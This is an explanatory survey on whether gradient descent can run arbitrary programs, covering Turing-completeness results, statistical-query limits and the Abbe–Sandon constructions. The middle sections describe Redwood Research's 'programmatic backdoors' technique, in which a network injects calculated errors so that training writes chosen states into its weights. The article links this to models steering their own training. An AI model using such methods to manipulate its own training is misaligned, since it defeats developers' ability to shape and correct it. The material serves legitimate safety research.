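# Can gradient descent on a neural network carry out arbitrary computation?

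## The question and the concepts it needs

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training a neural network. It starts from some setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections, and repeatedly changes them slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Researchers usually study it as a way to find good weights, but it can also be viewed as a machine that computes. At each step, a fixed rule turns the current weights and some training data into new weights, much as a processor turns the current contents of a computer's memory into new contents. The question is whether someone could set up a network so that training runs any program they choose, with the weights serving as memory and the gradients used to write to it.

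The answer depends on how the network is trained. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that training by gradient descent can match every efficient learning algorithm when each step uses a single example, but not when each step averages over many examples and adds a little noise. Understanding these results requires some terms from machine learning and the theory of computation.

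### Weights, losses and update rules

A feed-forward neural network is a graph of units without cycles. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The architecture is the graph together with its activation functions, without the values of the weights. The initialisation is the set of weight values before training. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, for instance as half the squared difference. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its derivative multiplied by a fixed number, the learning rate.

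A network with one weight w and output wx illustrates the arithmetic of a gradient descent step. Half the squared error is ½(wx − y)², and its derivative with respect to w is (wx − y)·x. Suppose w starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the example is x = 2 with label y = 3. The output is 1, the derivative is (1 − 3)·2 = −4, and the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1·(−4) = 0.9. On the same input, the network now outputs 1.8, which is closer to 3.

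This is one step of single-example SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which uses one fresh example per step. Suppose the next example is x = 1 with label 0. The derivative at w = 0.9 is 0.9, and the weight falls to 0.81. The final weight depends on the order of the data. If the two examples had arrived in the opposite order, the weight would have gone from 0.5 to 0.45 and then to 0.87.

Mini-batch SGD averages the derivatives over b fresh examples before it updates the weights. With both examples in one batch, the derivatives at w = 0.5 are −4 and 0.5, their average is −1.75, and the weight moves to 0.675. Full-batch gradient descent uses the same averaged update but reuses one fixed training set at every step, so over T steps it uses m examples in total, while mini-batch SGD uses T·b. In both cases, averaging discards the order of the examples within the batch and most of the information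 about each one. For example, derivatives of −2 and −1.5 would also average to −1.75. Any method of computing with large batches has to get around this loss of information.

### Machines, circuits and polynomial time

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It is simple, but it can carry out any computer algorithm. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, a current state from a finite list, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine looks up the current state and the symbol under the head, and the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) works through a small machine with six states and eleven rules that checks whether parentheses balance. The machine scans right until it meets a closing parenthesis, crosses it out,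 goes back left to cross out the matching opening one, and resumes. It accepts the string "()" in nine steps.

A Boolean circuit computes with AND, OR and NOT gates joined by wires, without cycles. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so handling inputs of every length, as a single Turing machine can, takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Each model can be converted into the other with moderate overhead. For a machine that runs for T steps, one can build a circuit in which each layer of gates computes the tape's contents at one step from its contents at the step before. Circuits also translate directly into neural networks. For bits a and b, a ReLU unit that computes max(a + b − 1, 0) is an AND gate, and one that computes max(1 − a, 0) is a NOT gate.

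An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. This limit matters because, when n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The theory also doesn't depend on the details of any one machine, because a Turing machine can simulate any reasonable model of computation with at most a polynomial increase in running time, as *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) states formally.

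### Computing by running a network

Most work that connects neural networks with Turing machines concerns what a network can compute with fixed weights. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, answered this for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, giving the network a state that changes over time. Each unit in their networks takes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

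Their construction treats the tape as two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest, and stores each stack as the value q of a single unit. This value is a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2, which here gives 1.25, and clips it to 1. To remove that symbol, it computes 4q − 2·1 − 1 = 1/4, the code for the remaining stack. To add a symbol, it divides q by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 keeps a gap between the values for stacks with a 0 on top and those with a 1 on top. Without that gap, no continuous function could read the top symbol. Siegelmann and Sontag needed 1,058 units for a universal machine, which takes the rules of any other machine as part of its input, and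 about four network steps for each machine step.

A longer tape needs more digits, so the numbers must be stored more precisely. One of Bates's implementations uses base 40 instead of base 4, so every removal from a stack multiplies the rounding error by 40. A 64-bit floating-point number then allows nine reliable removals, enough to check a string of eight parentheses.

Later papers extended the result to other architectures. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved it for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The proof assumes rational numbers of unlimited precision and a simplified attention mechanism that draws only on the best-matching positions in a sequence. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) dropped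 both assumptions, but its transformers grow in depth and width with the logarithm of the permitted running time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) constructed a ReLU network only four units wide that simulates any chosen Turing machine when applied repeatedly to its own output.

Bates's software package takes a machine's rule table and produces, without training, the weights of a transformer or recurrent network that executes it. Language models can do something similar less formally. In experiments from *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models were given a game's description and source code. They specified what each hidden unit should compute, then wrote out the weights. Many of those weights were in the hundreds, which makes the units behave like on/off switches.

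In all these cases, somebody chooses the weights, which then stay fixed. The computation's memory is stored in the activations or in the text the network generates. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Pérez and colleagues make this point about learning algorithms in general, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on automata tasks they can provably express. Finding the best weights for a given data set is intractable in the worst case, even for tiny networks.

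### Computing by training a network

When the training steps themselves compute, the memory is in the weights. Abbe and Sandon write one step of single-example SGD as

W(i) = W(i−1) − γ · ∇L(W(i−1); Xᵢ, F(Xᵢ)),

where γ is the learning rate, Xᵢ is the i-th example, F(Xᵢ) is its label and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Like the recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag, this is a fixed rule applied again and again to a list of numbers. But a designer has much less freedom with it. The change to each weight has to be the derivative of a loss through the network, and the rule applies to every weight, including those that encode the program. A careless design would overwrite its own instructions. Bates leaves open how far a compiled Turing machine would tolerate this kind of disturbance.

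One version of the question is trivial. It asks whether gradient descent can arrive at a network that computes a particular known function, such as a test for whether a 100-digit number is prime. A designer who knows the function can set the weights to compute it before training starts. Abbe and Sandon recall that a function computable in time T has a network of size on the order of T², and that if training starts from that network, the loss and the gradient are zero on every example, so training succeeds without changing the weights.

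The question is substantive only when the designer does not know the target function in advance. In one version, the designer sets the starting weights freely before the target is chosen from some class of functions, so information about the target must come from the training data. Abbe and Sandon work mainly with this version. Another version fixes the function and draws the starting weights at random, which is closer to ordinary practice and harder for the designer.

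When the target is unknown, it is natural to compare gradient descent with another learning algorithm. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) defines simulation through such a comparison. A class A of learning methods simulates a class B, up to a small loss δ, if for every method in B there is a method in A whose error is at most δ larger on every distribution of labelled data. The definition compares only final accuracy, so the intermediate steps need not correspond. It is still a demanding standard, because the method in B may run any polynomial-time program on its examples before it makes a prediction.

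### Examples, averages and parities

A sample-based method receives a list of labelled examples, may also use random bits, and outputs a predictor. The papers call this a PAC method, short for "probably approximately correct", although Abbe and colleagues concede that the term properly describes a class of learning problems rather than a method.

Statistical-query learning (SQ) is more restricted. In each round, the method submits a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives that function's average over the whole distribution, accurate to within some tolerance τ. A query can estimate, for instance, how often the label equals the first input bit. The method never receives individual examples. Averaging the function over roughly 1/τ² examples is enough to answer a query, so anything learnable from queries is also learnable from examples. The derivative of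 the loss with respect to a given weight is a function of the input and the label, so a gradient averaged over a very large batch amounts to a list of answers to statistical queries, one per weight.

Parity functions show how much the restriction costs. A parity function has a hidden subset of the input positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. Take three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be unknown bits that record which positions belong to the subset. The label is then s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃, with addition modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Three examples might be:

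| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the top equation to the bottom one cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the top one gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, applied to bits. For n bits, it needs slightly more than n random examples and runs in polynomial time.

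Averages give almost no information about which subset of bits determines the label. Over the eight possible inputs in this example, the label equals the first bit exactly half the time, and the same is true of the second and third bits. The parity of positions 1 and 2 also matches the label on exactly four inputs, as does every other wrong guess. Only a query about the correct subset gives a different result, and with 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to try. Michael Kearns, who introduced the statistical-query model, proved that learning parities takes exponentially many queries if the tolerance shrinks only polynomially. Parities are the standard test case for any claim about training because an algorithm that can store and combine individual examples learns them easily, while one that works only with approximate averages cannot feasibly learn them.

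### What a claim of universality may choose

The claim that gradient descent can run any program means that it can do so for some choice of architecture, starting weights, data, optimiser and numerical precision. The known theorems differ mainly in how much of this the designer can choose.

The architecture includes the activation function, and some proofs rely on an unusual one. Abbe and colleagues use a function made of five straight pieces with a flat stretch in the middle; with ordinary ReLU units, their construction would have to exempt some weights from training. In a fair theorem, the starting weights may be set by hand, but a polynomial-time procedure must be able to produce them without knowledge of the target. Otherwise the designer could do the difficult computation in advance and store the result in the starting weights. Pérez and colleagues limit how much computation may go into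 encoding a transformer's input for the same reason.

Training data can come from a fixed distribution that the designer does not control, as in learning theory, or the designer can choose the examples and their order. Universality is much weaker when the designer chooses, because the sequence of examples can itself encode the program. The optimiser includes the batch size, the learning rate, the loss function and any noise added to the updates.

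Several of the theorems depend on numerical precision. Abbe and colleagues clip every derivative to the range from −1 to 1, average over the batch, and round the result to a multiple of a number ρ, the gradient precision. In the one-weight example above, clipping turns −4 into −1, and averaging that with 0.5 gives −0.25. If ρ is 1/2, this value lies midway between two multiples and may round to −0.5 or 0, so a simulation has to work with either result. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that networks with arbitrary real numbers as weights can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because a single weight with infinitely many digits can hold an infinite table of answers. They therefore restrict their own networks to rational numbers.

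### Finite networks and growing families

Strictly speaking, no actual network is Turing complete. A network with p weights of d bits each has at most 2^(pd) settings, so training moves among finitely many states, and no finite set of states can hold an arbitrarily long tape. The same limit applies to running a network at fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps. They also proved that an agent that combines such transformers with an external memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine.

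Theorems get around this limit by using either a family of networks that grows with the problem, as circuits do, or an idealised unbounded memory. The looped transformer in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) takes the second approach. It computes with constant precision but uses its context, which grows by one token per step, as the tape. Cui, Wei and He (2026) complain in *Position* that the literature on transformers often fails to distinguish the two approaches. They say that a proof that needs a larger model for longer inputs gives a useful bound on resources but should not be called a proof of Turing completeness.

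They are right about the word, but the objection does little to weaken results on training. A laptop also has finitely many states, and nobody concludes that its processor can run only some programs. The important question is how fast the required network size grows. Nearly all the theorems on training are about families of networks. Abbe and Sandon build one network for each input length n, with polynomially many weights and training steps. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) uses feed-forward networks wide enough to hold the machine's entire tape for inputs of a fixed size. "Any program" then means any program within a stated limit on time and memory, and the network has to be large enough for that limit before training begins.

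## Writing a chosen value into a weight with one gradient step

To use weights as memory, a designer must make training store a chosen value in a chosen weight. Abbe and colleagues do this with a model small enough to work through by hand.

### The basic write

The model is

f_w(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x).

Here Φ(x) is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the input x, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·Φ(x) multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. All the weights in w start at 0, so the output is 1 for every input. With the loss ½(f − y)², where the label y is 0 or 1, the derivative with respect to w is (f − y)·(−Φ(x)). A learning rate of 1 then gives the update

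w ← w + (f − y)·Φ(x).

If the label is 0, the error f − y is 1 and the new w equals Φ(x). If the label is 1, the output is already correct, so the error is 0 and w stays at 0.

Suppose the input has two bits and Φ(x) = (1, x₁, x₂). The input 01 with label 0 leaves w = (1, 0, 1), and the same input with label 1 leaves w = (0, 0, 0). Because the first entry of Φ is always 1, we can read the label from the first weight. If that weight is 1, the label was 0 and the other two weights hold the input; if it is 0, the label was 1 and the input is lost.

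In a batch, the same step stores an average. Take four examples:

| Input | Φ(x) | Label | Error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 00 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 11 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |

The contributions sum to (3, 1, 2), and dividing by four gives w = (0.75, 0.25, 0.5). From these weights we can work out that three of the four examples had label 0, and that of those three, one had x₁ = 1 and two had x₂ = 1. But the inputs 10, 01 and 01 would have given the same weights. Whether anyone can recover a single example from such averages depends on the batch size and the numerical precision.

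Φ can be any function the network can compute, including the output of a large circuit that reads both the current example and the weights written earlier. Because each step can store the result of such a calculation, gradient steps can run programs as well as store values.

### An error, a target and isolation

On a single example, gradient descent changes each weight by minus the product of the learning rate, the error and the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The learning rate and the error are the same for every weight, so the derivative determines which weights change. Writing to one weight therefore requires a non-zero error, a non-zero derivative at that weight and a zero derivative at every other weight.

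Isolating the other weights is the hardest part, and the basic model fails at it on the second step. Suppose w = (1, 0, 1) after the first example, and the same example arrives again. Then w·Φ(x) is 2, the output is −1 and the error is −1, so the update subtracts Φ(x), which returns w to (0, 0, 0) and erases what the first step stored.

Abbe and colleagues avoid this by giving every step of the program its own memory weights, which change during that step and never again. A program that runs for k steps and stores p numbers at each step uses k·(p + 1) trainable weights, plus some that hold random bits from the start. The extra weight per step belongs to a step counter. Memory of this kind grows with the running time, but only in proportion to it. (The earlier construction of Abbe and Sandon writes differently, by flipping the sign of a weight.)

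That still leaves the weights of the circuit that computes Φ, which training would also change by default.

### Flat regions

Abbe and Sandon protect the circuit with an activation function that is constant over some range of inputs. When a unit's input lies in that range, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its output. The derivative is exactly zero, so gradient descent doesn't change those weights, and no gradient passes back through the unit to earlier weights.

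Abbe and colleagues give explicit gates. Their five-piece activation function is flat at both ends as well as in the middle: it is constant at −2 for inputs below −3 and at 2 for inputs above 2. A unit represents the bit 1 by the output 2 and the bit 0 by the output −2. For an AND gate, both incoming connections have weight 2, and a connection of weight −4 comes from a unit that always outputs 1:

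| Bits | Input to the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 | −2 |
| 0, 0 | −4 − 4 − 4 = −12 | −2 |

In every row the input falls on a flat piece. Changing the −4 to 4 gives an OR gate, and a single connection of weight −2 gives NOT. A network of these gates can compute anything a Boolean circuit can, and gradient descent never changes its weights. ReLU units don't have this property. ReLU is flat only where its output is zero, so gradient descent would change the weights of a ReLU gate that outputs 1.

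A network made only of flat units could not learn anything, so the memory weights need a route to the output that the protected circuit can open and close. In the network of Abbe and colleagues, the signal from a memory weight passes through two parallel units, which both feed a third unit on the way to the output. A control unit, driven by the protected circuit, connects to the two parallel units with weights 10 and −10. When the control unit outputs 2, one parallel unit receives about 20 and the other about −20. Their outputs, 2 and −2, cancel, so the third unit operates on the flat middle piece of its activation function and no gradient reaches the memory weight. When the control unit outputs 0, all three units operate on sloped pieces. The network's output then changes by half as much as the memory weight does, and with a learning rate of 2 the weight moves by exactly the error.

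The gradient step also changes the other weights along an open path. This does no harm, because the protected circuit opens each path for only one step, and the control weights are large enough to close it afterwards. An open path also shifts the network's output by +1/24 or −1/24. Additional units cancel this shift to keep the error at its planned size.

Reading the memory must not change it either. The units that read a stored value first multiply it by a large number, so that neighbouring values are 12 apart and each unit's input is always at least 6 or at most −6. The activation function is again flat in those ranges, so the circuit receives the stored number as clean binary digits and sends no gradient back.

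### The step counter

Gradient descent runs the same network at every step, and only the weights change. For the network to do something different at step 7 than at step 6, the weights must also store the step number.

The basic write can't supply it, because it sometimes leaves no mark. An example with label 1 changes nothing, and the next step would simply repeat the last one. Abbe and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the output, along with a counter weight κ for each step:

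f(x) = 1 + ε − w·Φ(x) − κ.

When w and κ are 0, the output is 1 + ε. The error is then ε for label 1 and 1 + ε for label 0, so κ rises in either case. In the proof, ε is 2ρ, where ρ is the gradient precision. Rounding can take away at most ρ, so κ always ends up at ρ or more.

The drawback is a small residue in the memory. If ρ is 0.01, an example with label 1 and Φ(x) = (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.02, 0, 0.02) before rounding, whereas the basic write would leave zeros. The residue and the rounding error together can make a stored value wrong by up to 3ρ. The proof sets ρ to a quarter of the error that the simulated method tolerates, so the stored values stay accurate enough.

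A switching function then selects the active step. It passes on the part of the model for step t only if the counter weight for step t − 1 is at least ρ and the one for step t is still below ρ/2. Once all the counter weights have risen, training has finished its computation and the switch passes on the final predictor.

Even a two-step program can branch. Suppose the first step stores the bit x₁ of its example, and the second step stores x₂ of its own example if the first stored bit is 1, and x₃ if it is 0. If the second example is 010, with the label that step two responds to, then the second step stores x₂, which is 1, when the first stored bit is 1, and x₃, which is 0, when the first stored bit is 0.

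Rounding prevents a gradient from flowing back to the first memory weight, even though the second step depends on that weight here. Every gradient entry is a multiple of ρ, so with a learning rate of 1, every memory weight that starts at 0 stays a multiple of ρ. Abbe and colleagues make each later step's dependence on the stored values flat in a small neighbourhood of every such multiple, so the gradient with respect to those values is zero. Low precision therefore makes the memory more stable in this part of the proof, although it destroys information in a large batch.

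### Why the queries alternate between labels

The network receives the input x but not the label, which enters the calculation only through the error. This limits what one step can record. A model whose output starts at 1 has no error on examples with label 1, so it can store facts only about examples with label 0. Conversely, the output of f_w(x) = w·Φ(x) starts at 0, so this model can store facts only about examples with label 1.

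A starting output of ½ produces an error for both labels, but the errors have opposite signs. An example with label 0 adds ½Φ(x) to the weights, and one with label 1 subtracts ½Φ(x). If a batch contains one example of each label and both have the same Φ, the two contributions cancel and the weights stay at 0.

Abbe and colleagues alternate between labels, using label 1 on odd steps and label 0 on even steps. They split any query about both labels into one part per label, and the circuit adds the two answers. This at most doubles the number of steps. Because the order is fixed, the designer can also build the right starting output into each step before training begins.

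### Supplying the error on purpose

In this construction, the error carries information the network lacks, namely the label. *Programmatic backdoors*, a 2023 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead starts with a network that already predicts the labels well and makes its predictions wrong by a calculated amount, so that the update stores a value the designer chose.

The stored value s is the state of a state machine, a device whose next state depends on its current state and the current input. Write φ(x, s) for the next state. If the network somehow had access to the correct answer y, its output could be

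N(x) = stopgrad(y − φ(x, s)) + s.

Stop-gradient is a machine-learning software operation that passes a value forward unchanged and blocks its gradient during backpropagation. The error is N(x) − y = s − φ(x, s), where φ(x, s) is the next state. Because of the stop-gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to s is 1, so a step with learning rate 1 replaces s by φ(x, s) exactly. Suppose s is a counter at 5, the next state is 6 and the correct answer is 0.3. The network outputs 0.3 − 6 + 5 = −0.7, which is too low by 1, and the update raises s to 6. If the next state is 5 instead, the network outputs 0.3 and s does not change.

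A real network has only a prediction ŷ in place of y, and its learning rate α is usually far below 1. The post therefore uses the output ŷ + (s − s′)/√α, where s′ is the next state and both ŷ and s′ pass through a stop-gradient. The error and the derivative each contribute a factor of 1/√α, which together cancel the α in the update. With several state weights and a single output, the offset is proportional to the distance between the current and next lists of states. The slope of that distance is steepest for the weight furthest from its target, so one error can move all the weights to their targets.

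This form of memory is very efficient because one weight stores one real number and each write takes a small, constant number of operations. The Redwood researchers regard it as a lower bound on how efficiently a network could use training to store information.

Without the stop-gradient, the predictor would also receive gradients and would learn to include the opposite of the deliberate error in its prediction. The total error would then shrink to zero, and the writes would stop.

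The post describes several ways to build a stop-gradient from ordinary parts, but none is entirely satisfactory. One is a steep sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at 0 and 1. For a bit b, the unit computes σ(1000·(b − ½)), so the sigmoid's input is −500 or 500, where the curve is almost perfectly flat. For values with more than two levels, sigmoids can form a staircase, and d layers of n sigmoids give around nᵈ steps. Abbe and colleagues also use flat regions, but their gradient there is exactly zero rather than tiny. According to the post, a network would need a great deal of control over its own activations to create such a staircase pattern.

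Another method replaces a weight θ with a larger weight θ/c and multiplies its output by a small constant c. The output stays the same, but the effective learning rate is multiplied by c². With c = 0.001, training changes the weight's effect a million times more slowly. This only delays the damage, unless the updates become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

ReLU units work less well. The difference of two steep ReLU functions is a step whose top is flat only if the two slopes are equal. The slopes are separate weights, so training changes them separately and the top tilts. The Redwood researchers suspect that better methods exist, so a stop-gradient may not have to be as complicated as theirs.

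### The experiments

The first experiment in the post uses a toy task in which the network receives pairs of normally distributed numbers (x₁, x₂) and should output 1 if |x₁| + |x₂| exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. One weight should also count the inputs for which x₁ exceeds 3. A single layer of 40 sigmoids serves as the stop-gradient, so the network consists almost entirely of additions, multiplications and sigmoids.

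The experiment compared two label predictors, each with four hidden units. One had weights set by hand to solve the task exactly, and the other started from random weights and learned the task from 500,000 examples. The count was inaccurate with the learned predictor, even though its imperfections were small.

This is because the update rule turns a prediction error of e into a state error of √α·e. With α = 0.01 and e = 0.05, each step shifts s by 0.005. If the counter goes up by 1 for each input, that shift is only 1/200 of a count, but each deliberate error has to be 10, which is enormous for a task whose answers are 0 and 1. The designer can store the count on a smaller scale, as in a further run with two counters, where 0.07 stood for a count of 7. The deliberate error then falls to 0.1, but the same shift of 0.005 becomes half a count. A predictor that is off by 0.05 in the same direction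 every time would advance the counter by one every two steps, even if no input crossed the threshold.

An accurate memory requires either an accurate predictor or a large, visible loss. The researchers suggest working out how much computation is possible with an imperfect predictor, since a strict enough limit might rule out this behaviour in real models.

Their other main experiment uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They flipped a proportion p of the images in each batch and tried to make one weight match p. One small convolutional network classified the digits with 94% accuracy, and another judged whether an image was flipped with 99% accuracy. Because both networks made mistakes, the researchers gave up on exact writes. Instead, they added an incentive to close the gap between the weight and p by scaling the classifier's scores by a factor that depended on that gap.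 Over five passes through the data, this worked well for a wide range of incentive strengths.

A counter builds on its previous value, so every faulty write stays in the total. But a proportion can be estimated afresh from each batch, so later updates gradually correct a bad one. The MNIST result is good evidence that a trained network can maintain a running statistic in a weight, but much weaker evidence for general computation, where one wrong bit can corrupt every later step.

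The worry that a model might steer its own training partly motivated the post, though its authors think this construction is very unlikely to arise in early transformative AI. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a 2026 post, notes that convincing evidence of such steering is lacking.

### Batches and optimisers with internal state

Batches limit the Redwood scheme more than they limit the scheme of Abbe and colleagues. Each example in a batch produces its own target state, and the update averages them. This is easy to fix for a counter if the designer knows the batch size. Suppose the counter is at 5 and two of the four inputs in a batch are above the threshold. The targets are 6, 5, 6 and 5, which average 5.5. Multiplying the change of 0.5 by four brings the counter to 7, the correct count.

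Suppose the state should hold the largest input so far, which is 5, and the batch contains 7, 3, 9 and 4. The targets are 7, 5, 9 and 5. Their average is 6.5, but the correct answer is 9, and no fixed multiplier turns the average into the correct answer for every batch. The scheme works only for state machines whose updates can be added up, such as those that track a number or a proportion.

Many networks are trained with more elaborate optimisers than plain gradient descent, which cause a different problem. SGD with momentum keeps a running average m of past gradients and moves the weights along that average. *DP-Adam-AC* (2025) gives a form in which each new gradient g changes m to βm + (1 − β)g, and the weight then moves by −ηm, where η is the learning rate. With β = 0.9 and η = 1, a gradient meant to raise a counter from 5 to 6 raises it only to 5.1. Even if every later gradient is zero,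 the counter goes on to 5.19 and 5.271, and approaches 6 over dozens of steps. Both means of isolation require a weight with zero gradient to stay where it is, but under momentum any weight that has recently changed keeps moving.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides the update by its square root. On the first step this leaves g/|g|, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so gradients of 0.01 and 1 move the weight by almost the same distance. The designer can still choose the direction of a write but can no longer set its size through the size of the error.

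To correct for all this, the network would need to use the optimiser's stored averages, which it can't access. The Redwood researchers conclude that their idea can't be applied to optimisers with internal state, though they allow that further research might adapt it. Abbe and colleagues prove their theorems for plain gradient descent. They note that the learning rate may vary from step to step, but this doesn't cover momentum, which carries old gradients into new updates.

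AdamW, a variant of Adam, adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. This would eventually break a circuit protected by flat regions. In the AND gate above, an input of −4 has to stay below −3, so the gate leaves its flat region once its weights have shrunk by a quarter. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, that takes about 29,000 steps.

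The objection applies most strongly to memory that the program rewrites. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026), which studies how fine-tuned models can reveal their training data, reports that when a weight changes repeatedly, the accumulated effects of Adam and AdamW make individual updates unrecoverable. If only one example ever changes a weight, its gradient can still be recovered at the end of training. The memory weights of Abbe and colleagues also change only once, so their construction may be adaptable to Adam, but that would need a new proof.

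### Later experiments

The closest later experiment comes from privacy research. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that someone who prepares a model's starting weights can make a single step of SGD store a training example in them. The same step deactivates the unit involved, so those weights stop changing for the rest of training. This worked in a small image classifier and in two standard transformers, ViT for images and BERT for text, with ordinary batches and over thousands of updates. It was not fully reliable. For example, when two examples in one batch activated the same unit, the weights held a mixture of both.

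This goes beyond the Redwood experiments by showing that a one-step write can survive in standard architectures. But Feng and Tramèr needed only to store examples, and their networks do not use a stored example to determine the next write, as a program would. The Redwood researchers had proposed embedding state machines in ordinary feed-forward networks or transformers as the next step, but no published experiment appears to have done so.

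## Running any learning algorithm on single examples

At every step, a program reads its memory, works out what comes next and writes the result, and it may overwrite the same bit many times. Abbe and Sandon designed a network in which single-example SGD does all of this, and used it to prove that training can match any efficient learning algorithm.

### The theorem

Suppose n-bit inputs come from some distribution, and their labels come from a target function drawn at random from a class, such as a parity with a randomly chosen hidden subset. Suppose also that a polynomial-time algorithm, given polynomially many labelled examples, predicts the label of a new input correctly with probability α. Abbe and Sandon state, as Theorem 1 of the conference version of their paper, *On the universality of deep learning*, that some network of polynomial size then reaches accuracy α − o(1) after polynomially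 many steps of single-example SGD, where o(1) is a loss in accuracy that shrinks to zero as n grows. They restate the result in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal in *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2023).

A polynomial-time procedure can produce the network and its starting weights from the learning algorithm alone, without the target function or the data. Each training example carries two extra input bits, which are fair coin flips. One of them is essential to how the network stores labels.

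The theorem provides a separate network for each algorithm, which is weaker than providing one network that works for all of them. In the reviews published on the NeurIPS machine-learning conference's page for *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), a referee objected to the word "universal" because the architecture depends on the algorithm. The objection is fair to the theorem as stated, though the same construction also yields a network that tries all short learning programs at once.

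### The protected circuit

One can divide any learning algorithm into steps that each use at most one new example. Each step calculates the network's output from the current input and the contents of memory, and also calculates the new contents of memory. For an efficient algorithm, a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can do both calculations, so the designer has to turn that circuit into a network that training won't alter.

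Abbe and Sandon use an activation function f that equals x³ when x is between −1 and 1. It is constant at 2 above 3/2 and at −2 below −3/2. Smooth rising curves join these parts, and the proof doesn't depend on their exact shape.

The gates are those of the later construction by Abbe and colleagues with the weights halved, and they represent bits by 2 and −2 in the same way:

| Gate | Weights from the incoming bits | Weight from the constant unit | Possible total inputs |
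|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | −2 | 2, −2, −6 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 2 | 6, 2, −2 |
| NOT | −1 | none | 2, −2 |

Every total in the last column lies beyond 3/2 or −3/2, where f is flat, so SGD never changes the circuit.

A circuit with b gates becomes b units. The gates that read the network's inputs need slightly different weights because an input bit arrives as 1 or −1. The gates that read memory need much larger weights because a stored bit arrives as a small positive or negative number. These gates are also flat, so reading a bit doesn't change it.

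### A bit stored as the sign of a weight

The memory consists of many copies of one gadget, each holding one bit. In its simplest form, the gadget is a chain of six connections from a unit with a fixed output of 2, through five other units, to the network's output unit. The sign of the first weight in the chain stores the bit, with positive for 0 and negative for 1. The circuit reads the bit from the first unit after that weight, whose output has the same sign.

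A control unit switches the chain on and off through a negative weight to the fourth of the five units. When the control unit outputs 2, it exactly cancels the signal from the third unit, so the fourth unit's total input is zero. The cube and its slope are both zero there, so nothing reaches the output unit and no gradient reaches the chain. When the control unit outputs 0, the signal passes through and the six weights become trainable. This is why f has a cubic piece in the middle. If that piece were a straight line through zero, cancelling the signal would still stop the chain's output, but the slope would not be zero and training would keep changing the weights.

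The weight of the control connection must not change either. While the chain is closed, the slope after that connection is zero, so the derivative with respect to its weight is zero. While the chain is open, the derivative is also zero, because it is proportional to the output of the unit that feeds the connection, and the control unit outputs 0. The control unit adds half of a gate's output to a constant 1, so its total input is 0 or 2, and f is flat at both values.

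### Deriving the sign flip

To write to an open gadget, SGD has to turn the first weight into its exact negative in one step. Call the six weights w₁ to w₆, and let u be the amount that the open chain adds to the input of the output unit. The signal starts at 2, and each of the five units cubes what it receives, so

u = 2²⁴³ · w₁²⁴³ · w₂⁸¹ · w₃²⁷ · w₄⁹ · w₅³ · w₆.

The weight wᵢ appears with the power 3^(6−i). The derivative of u with respect to wᵢ is therefore 3^(6−i)·u/wᵢ.

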